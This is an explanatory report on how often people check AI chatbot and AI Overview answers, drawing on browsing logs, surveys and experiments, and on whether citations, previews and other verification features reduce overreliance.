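# Whether people use verification tools for AI answers, and whether the tools help them

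## What does checking an AI answer involve?

A traditional search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the reader to choose among them. An AI chatbot or AI search page writes an answer, using pages it finds or what its underlying model learned in training. The AI product most people encounter is Google's AI Overviews, the summary above Google's ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) puts its audience at more than two billion people, many of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the text. Most answers to simple factual questions are right, but the wrong ones are just as fluent, so a reader can rarely identify them by style.

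Companies therefore add verification features, meaning anything in an AI product intended to help a person judge whether an output is correct. Whether people use these features and whether the features help them both depend on how much work checking takes and where people make mistakes while checking.

### The main kinds of verification feature

The most common verification tool is the source link, a small numeral, icon or website name after a sentence. Someone who asks which vaccines they need for a trip to Kenya may get a reply with a link to a government travel page. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) catalogued nine chatbots in July 2025 and found that all nine placed references inside the text of their answers. Seven also had hover previews, small cards that appear when the user rests the pointer on a link. Someone checking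 when a museum closes can see from the card that the link leads to the museum's own site, without leaving the chat.

A quoted passage goes further by putting the source's words next to the answer. For example, an assistant that answers a question about the notice period in a lease might print the relevant clause under its answer.

Confidence indicators are labels, numbers, highlights or phrases that show how sure the system is of all or part of an answer. The double-check button in Google's Gemini chatbot worked roughly like this in 2024. According to Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, the button searched the web for the chatbot's statements and coloured a statement green if it found similar content and orange if it didn't.

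People can also use a second model to check an answer, for example by pasting one chatbot's tax advice into another and asking whether it is right. Some models are built for checking, such as HallOumi, an open-source model that takes a statement and a source document and labels the statement "supported" or "unsupported", with a score.

Standing warnings are the least specific kind because they are the same for every answer. Google warns under every AI-generated search response that it may include mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A required review step, at the other extreme, blocks the next action until a person has looked at the output. For example, a clinic's note-writing software may file an AI-drafted note only after the doctor signs it.

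### Five steps, and how each can fail

Checking an answer takes five steps: notice a reason to doubt it, decide to check, find the evidence, compare it with the claim, and correct the answer. The pages an AI answer cites may not support its claims. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put thousands of health questions to Google. In one, a parent asked whether she should call a doctor after her child had bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the pages it cited contained.

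1. *Notice a reason to doubt.* "Keep the child awake" is familiar advice. A parent who has heard it before has no cue to stop at that sentence rather than any other.
2. *Decide to check.* She may feel a flicker of doubt and let it go, because the child is crying, or because a row of links already looks like proof.
3. *Find the evidence.* The overviews in this study that cited anything cited 8.5 pages on average, so she has to choose a page and then find the right paragraph on it. Sometimes there is nothing to open: 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation attached.
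4. *Compare it with the claim.* A page on head injuries may well mention sleep somewhere. A hurried reader could take a line about watching for unusual drowsiness as support for keeping the child awake, which is a different instruction.
5. *Correct the answer.* Suppose she gets this far and sees that no page backs the instruction. That does not make it false. She still has to learn what to do, from a doctor or a better source, and she may just rephrase the question and accept whatever comes back.

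An error survives if any of the five steps fails. If a person completed each step 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, she would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The features act at different points in this chain. Warnings and confidence indicators are meant to raise doubt. A required review step removes the choice of whether to check, but it can't ensure that the person checks carefully. Links and previews shorten the search for evidence, and a quoted passage puts the evidence next to the claim. Hardly any of the features help the person correct the answer.

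Using a second model's verdict saves the most work, because the person doesn't have to find the evidence or compare it with the claim, but the verdict can be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements, and the two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans judged that the source supported the statement, while HallOumi marked it as unsupported, so a person who followed its verdicts would have rejected a fair number of well-supported claims. Xu and colleagues found closer agreement with Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a general-purpose model, which matched the human label on 98 of 100 verdicts.

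### Reliance and mental effort

Reliance means acting on an AI output. Trust is an attitude towards the output or the system, and either can easily occur without the other. For example, a student who distrusts chatbots in general may still copy an answer into an essay.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data described Artemis II, NASA's 2026 crewed mission, as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A student who copies that claim over-relies on the AI. Another overview correctly credited Ryan Coogler with winning his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A student who deletes that sentence because "AI makes things up" under-relies on it. A feature can reduce one problem and increase the other. For example, a warning that scared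 people into rejecting every answer would eliminate overreliance but make the product useless.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task requires. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. People fill it in right after a task and rate the workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The scores measure how hard the task felt, but not whether anyone caught an error.

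### A link that exists and a link that supports the claim

Early criticism of AI citations was largely about links that led nowhere or to the wrong place. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles at each of twenty news publishers and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools often gave confident wrong answers when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links.

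Those tools are long out of date, and dead links are now a smaller part of the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as "deep research agents", systems that run many web searches and write a long report with citations. It checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specifics of the claim. The contrast was starkest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for which every link worked and 94% of pages were on topic, but 48% supported the claim.

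When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

The third test was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it and uncertain cases counted as failures. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but the gap between "on topic" and "supports the claim" is too wide for the scoring rules to explain easily. That gap matters a great deal for checking because a person who hovers over a link, or opens it and glances at the headline, has established only that the page exists and is on topic, which are the two tests nearly every citation passes. Google cautioned that the page linked from a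 green highlight in Gemini's double-check feature was not necessarily the one the chatbot had used to write its answer.

### How often answers and citations are wrong

The error rate of AI answers depends heavily on the questions, and it is low for short factual ones. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, analysed 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder reported that Oumi found AI Overviews correct 85% of the time when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes". Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the two results to October and February, about four months apart.

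Models make more errors on harder questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, the most accurate model in late 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 79%. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate is easy to misread. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were wrong.

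The lowest rate on the test is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 51% at its highest effort setting in September, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). For someone checking answers, this difference may matter as much as accuracy, because a reply of "I don't know" gives the reader a reason to look elsewhere that a guess doesn't. The questions are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis dropped those that had become too easy, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

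When NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false news claims then spreading online, the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Other answers are only partly wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some gave old figures as current, and some presented a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. A reader in Scotland who gets the English rule, with a link to a genuine government page, has little reason to doubt the answer.

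Citations are faulty more often than answers are wrong, at least on simple questions. In Oumi's test, 56% of the correct answers with Gemini 3 came with links that did not fully support them, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

The best-documented figure for unsupported claims comes from Xu and colleagues, who collected AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split each overview into individual claims, about 13 on average, and compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages conflicted with each other. More than half of the overviews (58%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

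Some of this rate is due to the study's method. The researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Live weather figures had also often changed by the time the researchers fetched the source.

Agnoli and colleagues tested the same product in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%), whereas Xu and colleagues had found 95% of health claims supported, the highest share for any topic. The questions probably account for much of the gap, because HealthBench questions average 44 words and include a lot of personal detail, while trending searches are mostly a few words long.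 Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, and HallOumi is stricter than Grok, a difference that Agnoli and colleagues could correct for only roughly. The estimate from Agnoli and colleagues is likely the better guide for someone typing out a long description of symptoms.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. They found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40% and 39% of the available points). Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. A parent could therefore open every link and confirm every sentence, but still not learn about a symptom that needs hospital care.

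## How often do people check AI answers?

In browsing records from March 2025, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. Yet nearly all of the American AI users surveyed two months later said they verified answers at least some of the time.

Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. Uptake is the share of occasions when people use a verification feature available to them. For source links, researchers usually report a click-through rate, the share of answers, pages or sessions in which a person opens a link. A session can contain a dozen answers and a person can have hundreds of sessions, so the same behaviour can produce a low rate per answer and a high rate per person.

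### Clicks from Google and ChatGPT

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, is the most direct record of what people do with AI Overviews. It tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. They visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview. In 1% of visits to pages with an overview, the next page the person opened was one of the sources it cited, which works out at between 100 and 200 clicks over the month.

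The true rate may be a little higher. The researchers matched only the first three links, the most that Google showed on a desktop screen before the user expanded the list, so they missed clicks on later links. They also collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the visits, and some overviews may have cited different pages by then. But even if the true rate were three times as high, 97 in 100 visits would not include a click on a cited source.

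People could also have checked an overview against the ordinary search results below it. They clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an overview (26% against 16%). These differences persisted after adjusting for the query's length and wording and for each panelist's habits, but the study was observational, so it can't prove that the overviews caused them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment that provides better evidence of cause, in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%.

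The fullest data on ChatGPT come from Comscore, a company that measures web traffic. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used its records of US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Their main unit is the session, which starts when a household opens a conversation or returns to it after more than an hour. Of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, 5.4% led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from ChatGPT to an outside website during the ten months.

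The rate per session rose during the study from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, while OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's web search feature from paying subscribers to everyone. For July 2025, Shi and colleagues could also measure the rate per message. Of the 184,030 messages that logged-in users sent, 1.3% were followed by an outside visit, and 1.0% were followed by one within five minutes. This is roughly consistent with the rate per session, since a session of five messages would have about a 6% chance of a visit if each message had an independent 1.3% chance.

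Neither number measures how often people check answers. Many of the sessions involved no web search, so someone who wanted a birthday poem or a spreadsheet formula may have had no link to click. Some of the visits also had nothing to do with checking. ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors to software tools than Google did, and about a quarter of the visits that the researchers could classify landed on a site's homepage, where people would seldom go to confirm a specific claim. Omissions could also make the count too low. It leaves out visits for which the browser didn't record where the person came from, as well as downloaded documents, which may matter for people who read scientific papers as PDFs.

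People visited outside sites more often when they seemed to be doing technical or scholarly work. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what anyone typed, so they inferred the type of work from the other sites a household visited in the fifteen minutes before and after a session. An outside visit followed 13.6% of sessions when those sites were mostly for software developers and 12.9% when they were mostly academic. The rate was among the lowest when they were mostly encyclopedias, tutorials and similar reference sites, which surrounded a large share of ChatGPT use.

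These records are more than a year old. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT's search volume was one-fifth of Google's, counting only ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search. So more sessions probably include links now than in early 2025, and the rate per session may have continued to rise.

### People with more reason to check

Scientists should be keener than most people to look at the evidence behind an answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, runs a research assistant called Asta, which has two tools. ScholarQA writes a report with citations, and clicking a citation shows excerpts from the paper that support the claim. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with a short summary of each. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries to the two tools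 from February to August 2025.

In ScholarQA, the rate at which users clicked on the evidence for a claim rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth. This relative increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, which Haddad and colleagues plot in graphs but don't state in the text. It could be a rise from 4% to about 5%, or from 40% to about 51%. The users who came back for a fourth query may also have been more careful readers from the start.

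The appendix does give numbers for a different action, following a link from a report to the page of a cited paper. Users of ScholarQA, a tool built for research, did this in 5.5% of the reports that a language model had rated as good and in about 4% of those it had rated as poor. Users can also compare a claim with the relevant excerpt on the evidence card without leaving the report, so these low rates don't necessarily mean that few users check claims.

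Users clicked links much more often in PaperFinder, on at least 15% of its result lists, as one would expect from a tool for finding papers. The click rate fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues think the list itself gave experienced users enough context. The two click rates moved in opposite directions as users gained experience, and it isn't clear from either change whether people became more or less careful.

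Ouyang and Narechania catalogued how nine chatbots present their references. They also asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to all nine, such as why leaves change colour in the fall across different tree species and regions, then study each answer and judge whether it was right. The instructions didn't mention references, so the students could decide for themselves whether to use them.

The students mostly didn't check the chatbots' references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied, with average ratings mostly above 4 out of 5.

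The article doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicks on 12% of references would mean about one click per answer, which is fairly diligent. If the students clicked on references in only 12% of answers, they usually opened nothing. Ouyang and Narechania interpret their results this second way and describe verification as consistently low. Mouse movements also track attention imperfectly, since a student can read the name of a source without moving the mouse over it. With only 12 participants, the ranking of the chatbots is unreliable. Still, the participants left so many references alone even though their whole task was to evaluate accuracy.

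### Doubts that people type into the chat

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for replies from users who doubted an AI's answer, using two public collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the analysis used those from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who opted in to data collection. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

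They then had a language model label every pair. A pair qualified if the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the reply engaged with it, which was true of 368,644 pairs. The model sorted the qualifying replies into three groups:

- *Accepting:* the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- *Checking:* the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, without proposing a different answer.
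- *Challenging:* the user disputes the answer, or offers a correction or an alternative.

Suppose a chatbot gives Friday as the deadline for an application. Asking "Where does it say that?" counts as checking, and saying "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging. A user's reply that does both counts as challenging.

Checks and challenges together made up 28.7% of qualifying replies, or about 22% of all the pairs. Challenges were probably more common than checks. After a user accepted an answer, the next reply was a challenge 10.1% of the time and a check 8.2% of the time.

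This rate is much higher than any of the click rates for Google or ChatGPT, but it overstates how often people question answers. The data include an answer only if the user replied to it, which leaves out people who read an answer and left without visibly objecting. Adding one answer without a reply to each conversation would lower the share of answers that users questioned from 22% to 18%, and the collections also exclude every conversation that ended after a single answer. How the conversations were collected may matter too. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, possibly because people like to share conversations in which a chatbot got something embarrassingly wrong.

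The doubts were also unevenly spread across conversations. Biswas and Lin found that in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). Someone who asks for code can run it, so some of these users were probably reporting that it had failed.

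The labels are decent but not fully tested. One human reviewer read 200 replies that the model had labelled as "checking" and agreed with 89% of the labels. The reviewer agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many replies expressing doubt the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would have labelled the replies the same way.

A bigger limitation is that the records don't include clicks. If a user opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on to the next question, the model would label the reply as accepting. But most users may have had little to open, because only 1.33% of the qualifying answers contained a written web address. More of them, 31.9%, appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority. Exporting the conversations may have removed some links, so users may have seen more than the records show.

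Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak form of checking, because a second confident reply from the same system is not independent evidence.

### What people report

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults from a YouGov panel who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did.

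The survey defined verification broadly. It asked how often people took each of seven steps, including looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources, comparing several chatbots and discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or relative. Looking online, reviewing sources and seeing what other people had written were the most common. Few people compared chatbots or asked the AI how confident it was.

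Other answers in the same survey suggest less diligent checking. On a five-point scale, respondents' average agreement was 3.41 with the statement that they often double-check AI responses, and 3.12 with "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false." A group of committed checkers would have rejected the second statement. In interviews that Warren and colleagues ran before the survey, one person described clicking on sources, but not when in a rush.

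The number is much lower when a survey asks about something more specific. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people on the research platform Prolific about where they got health information. Sixty-three had used AI chatbots, and only 12 of them (19%) had cross-checked the information they received. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 30%. People cross-checked information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media more often than information from chatbots.

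The third survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers, asked people whether they would click on media links in AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. The association has an interest in drawing attention to low numbers because its members lose readers when people don't click. The question also covered only links to media sites, and people could use other links to check an answer.

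The Ipsos survey also suggests that regular users click less. Around a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Evidence clicks in Asta show the opposite pattern. Asta and AI Mode users differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that a researcher who has to cite a paper gets more from learning to use the evidence cards than an everyday searcher gets from opening links.

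### Why surveys and logs disagree

#### Different units

The gap between 94.7% and 1% arises mostly because Warren and colleagues counted people, while browsing studies count occasions. A person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully report checking some of the time, even though they check only 2% of answers. The table shows the chance that someone would click at least once over many occasions, if each occasion had the same independent chance of a click.

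| Recorded rate | Over 10 occasions | Over 50 occasions | Over 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview (Chapekis and colleagues) | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1.3% of ChatGPT messages (Shi and colleagues) | 12% | 48% | 73% |
| 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions (Shi and colleagues) | 43% | 94% | over 99% |

At the ChatGPT rate, a person with one session a week would almost certainly open an outside page within a year, though individual rates vary. Households in the Comscore data averaged about seven ChatGPT sessions each. If every household had had seven sessions and clicked at the same rate, about a third would have visited an outside page at least once, but the actual share was about a quarter. The large share of households with no outside visits is therefore mainly due to how little most of them used ChatGPT on a desktop computer.

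#### Checks made elsewhere

People in the Warren survey most often checked AI answers by looking for more information online. When someone does this by opening a new tab and typing a search, it isn't included in the count of visits from ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo within thirty minutes. Much of this must be ordinary browsing, since people search for things all day, so 79% is better treated as an upper limit on this kind of checking than as an estimate.

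Laboratory studies confirm that people check in this way, though how much they check varies a lot. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, observed people who had both a web search engine and an AI chat. Some searched in detail to check what they had read, and others did nothing. Fourteen participants paid attention to the website or source an article came from. Some looked for agreement, and one felt ready to answer after combining the chat's reply with a video from the web search. The researchers report that nobody asked the chat for its sources, although one participant asked it which studies found that antioxidants help with female subfertility.

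*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded visits to other sites after a chatbot had answered. Some participants consulted other AI systems, while others used only non-AI sources. Those who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to check. Browsing logs miss checks made offline, such as talking to a health professional, which was the preferred way to validate health information from the internet in Yun and Bickmore's survey.

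#### Vague questions

Question wording alone can change the result a lot. About 96% of people in the Warren survey said they verified at least sometimes, while 19% of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey said they had cross-checked their health information. Both figures are self-reports from American or online panels, so exaggeration by respondents and differences in units can't easily explain the fivefold gap. The Warren survey asked about habits in general and offered seven ways to qualify, while Yun and Bickmore's asked what people had done with information they had obtained on one subject. One would expect people to check health information more than average, which makes the lower figure more notable.

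#### Flattering self-report

People know they are supposed to check AI answers, and many say they do. The Ipsos data show this most clearly because they measure something close to what the browsing records measure. In that survey, 34% of respondents said they would click on a media link on a Google page with an AI Overview. In the Pew browsing data, people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to such pages. Including all clicks on ordinary results raises the figure to about 9%, roughly a quarter of what people predicted.

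The comparison is rough because one study asked people in Britain what they would do, while the other recorded what people in the United States did. Someone looking at one example in a survey considers it more carefully than someone making their twentieth search of the day, so some of the difference may come from attention rather than from respondents wanting to look diligent. Either way, people's stated intention to click is a poor predictor of whether they will.

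Different units and vague questions could therefore explain most of the gap between the headline survey figure and the logs. They don't explain the Ipsos result, where people probably do overstate how much they check. To measure more precisely how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to survey people about their checking and record the same people's browsing.

### Clicks without checking, and checking without clicks

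A person may open a source to get more detail, use the site, or buy something, rather than to check the answer. Someone who opens a recipe link under an answer about dinner, for example, usually wants to cook. Even someone who wants to check the answer may read only the headline.

In the Asta data, users clicked links less often in weaker reports than in stronger ones, about 4% against 5.5%. This hints that people follow links more out of interest in the topic than distrust of the answer, since distrust should have led to more clicks in the weaker reports. Haddad and colleagues treat a click on a paper as a sign that the user was satisfied, and users who clicked were more likely to come back. However, the difference in click rates is small, and a language model rated the reports.

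Counting checks also doesn't measure how well people do them. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who understood chatbots better didn't check more often than others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they read more critically.

A session without an outside visit is just as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues point out that the answer may have satisfied the user, the user may have given up on the task, or the browser may have failed to record where a visit came from. Often people don't need to check an answer elsewhere. They can judge a friendlier version of an email by reading it, or test a formula by trying it. Others already know enough about the subject to recognise a right answer.

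Hover previews and quoted passages can let users check a source without clicking. If a company adds these features and its click-through rate then falls, it can't tell from that rate alone whether users are checking less or checking more quickly.

Failing to check an answer is more clearly neglect when people act on the answer and it could hurt them. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 63 people got health information from a chatbot. Of these, 30 followed the advice and only 12 cross-checked the information, so at least 18 followed the advice without cross-checking it.

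## How does effort decide whether people check?

Checking an AI answer takes work, and most checks on everyday questions find nothing wrong because most of the answers are right. According to the cost-benefit account, people weigh that work against what they expect to gain, often without noticing. Someone may well check a chatbot's answer about the dose of a medicine for a toddler, but has little reason to check its answer about a film's running time.

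A rival explanation is that people accept wrong answers because of a bias where a confident answer anchors them and they stop thinking. If people instead weigh the effort of checking, a company can get them to check more by making checks easier. But easier checks will go unused if people are simply anchored, and the product would have to push them to think.

### When a check pays

A simple inequality captures the cost-benefit account. A check pays when

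p × d × L > c

- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one.
- *L* is the loss the person avoids by catching it.
- *c* is the cost of the check, in the same unit as the loss.

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, 100 checks catch eight errors, or one per 12.5 minutes of checking. The checks are worthwhile only if the average error would waste more than 12.5 minutes. If a better model gets only 2% of answers wrong, 100 checks catch 1.6 errors, and the average error would have to waste more than 62.5 minutes.

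The table shows how large the loss must be to justify a check that catches 80% of errors.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Ten-second check | One-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 5% | 4.2 minutes | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 2% | 10.4 minutes | 62.5 minutes | 10.4 hours |

A quick check is worth the time only if it catches enough errors. Suppose someone spends ten seconds reading the headline of a cited page, and this catches 5% of errors. At a 10% error rate, the check saves time only if a missed error would waste more than 33 minutes, so it is a worse use of time than the one-minute check. Reading only the headline probably does catch few errors, since nearly every cited page is at least on topic.

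The rule leaves some things out. A check can mislead someone into rejecting a right answer, and it can teach them something even when the answer was fine. Checking also takes mental effort, which the time spent doesn't measure. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help lowered people's NASA-TLX workload ratings on 15 tasks but significantly changed how long they took on only three. If people use AI largely to spare themselves effort, a careful check reduces that benefit.

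### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran the first full test of this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies and 731 participants. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted just as many wrong AI suggestions when the suggestions came with explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading those explanations had been about as much work as doing the task. In one of the earlier experiments, people estimated a meal's calories from a photo. The explanation gave calories for each ingredient, and people had to judge those figures and add them up.

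The researchers chose mazes because they could control how difficult they were. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which exit was correct. In most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation in the form of the path the AI had supposedly taken. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

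#### Harder mazes

The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no difference in the small ones. It also made no reliable difference in the medium mazes, where the researchers had predicted it would.

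This fits the account fairly well. Tracing the highlighted path saves a lot of searching in a large maze, but in a small one it is hardly easier than solving the maze.

#### Harder and easier explanations

Another group was given the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and had to follow it across the maze by eye. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

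The researchers then made the mistakes easier to see. In one version the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing one. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were each given. That is a small sample, so the true acceptance rate may not be zero, but people clearly didn't agree with the AI automatically.

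#### Higher rewards

In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in this study, so even a perfect check was worth at most 12.5 cents on average with the high bonus, and a quarter of a cent with the low bonus of one cent. At the usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a worker earns the first amount in about 38 seconds and the second in less than one second. On money alone, it made no sense to check a large maze for the low bonus.

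In the statistical models, adding the highlighted path reduced overreliance by more than twice as much as raising the bonus fiftyfold (estimates of 2.47 and 0.93). This is encouraging for companies that want people to catch more errors, because they can change how they display evidence but usually can't change how much an error harms the user.

The last study measured how much pay people would give up to have the highlighted path. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So people value help that saves them effort. But highlights hadn't reliably reduced overreliance in either small or medium mazes, so the amount people give up for a feature is an imperfect guide to whether it protects them from errors.

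#### How far the maze results go

The results are good evidence that effort affects whether people accept AI suggestions, but weaker evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted how many wrong suggestions people accepted, not how often they checked. A highlighted path could lower that count by making people more willing to check (a lower *c*) or by making each check more likely to succeed (a higher *d*). The bonus is a better test of willingness because it left the mazes and explanations unchanged.

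The second and third studies also reused groups from the first and recruited the new groups later, so people weren't randomly assigned to see highlights or written directions. A maze has one right answer, and the path shown always exposed the AI's mistake. A link to a web page rarely does this, and it's less clear whether quoted passages or other kinds of evidence can.

### What money and feedback change with chatbots

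Two sets of experiments with language models test the benefit side of the account. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time.

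In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group with neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the account predicts. Still, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers despite the money and feedback. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from caring more and how much from learning how often the chatbot was wrong.

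Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without this kind of feedback. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their chatbot got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In some groups, they gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

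With money at stake, people asked for the chatbot's advice less often, as predicted, but the change was not nearly enough to undo the harm from bad advice. The average number of questions on which they asked fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another that reminded people of the stakes before every question. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second. People who faced the same stakes without a chatbot got 33% and 27% right.

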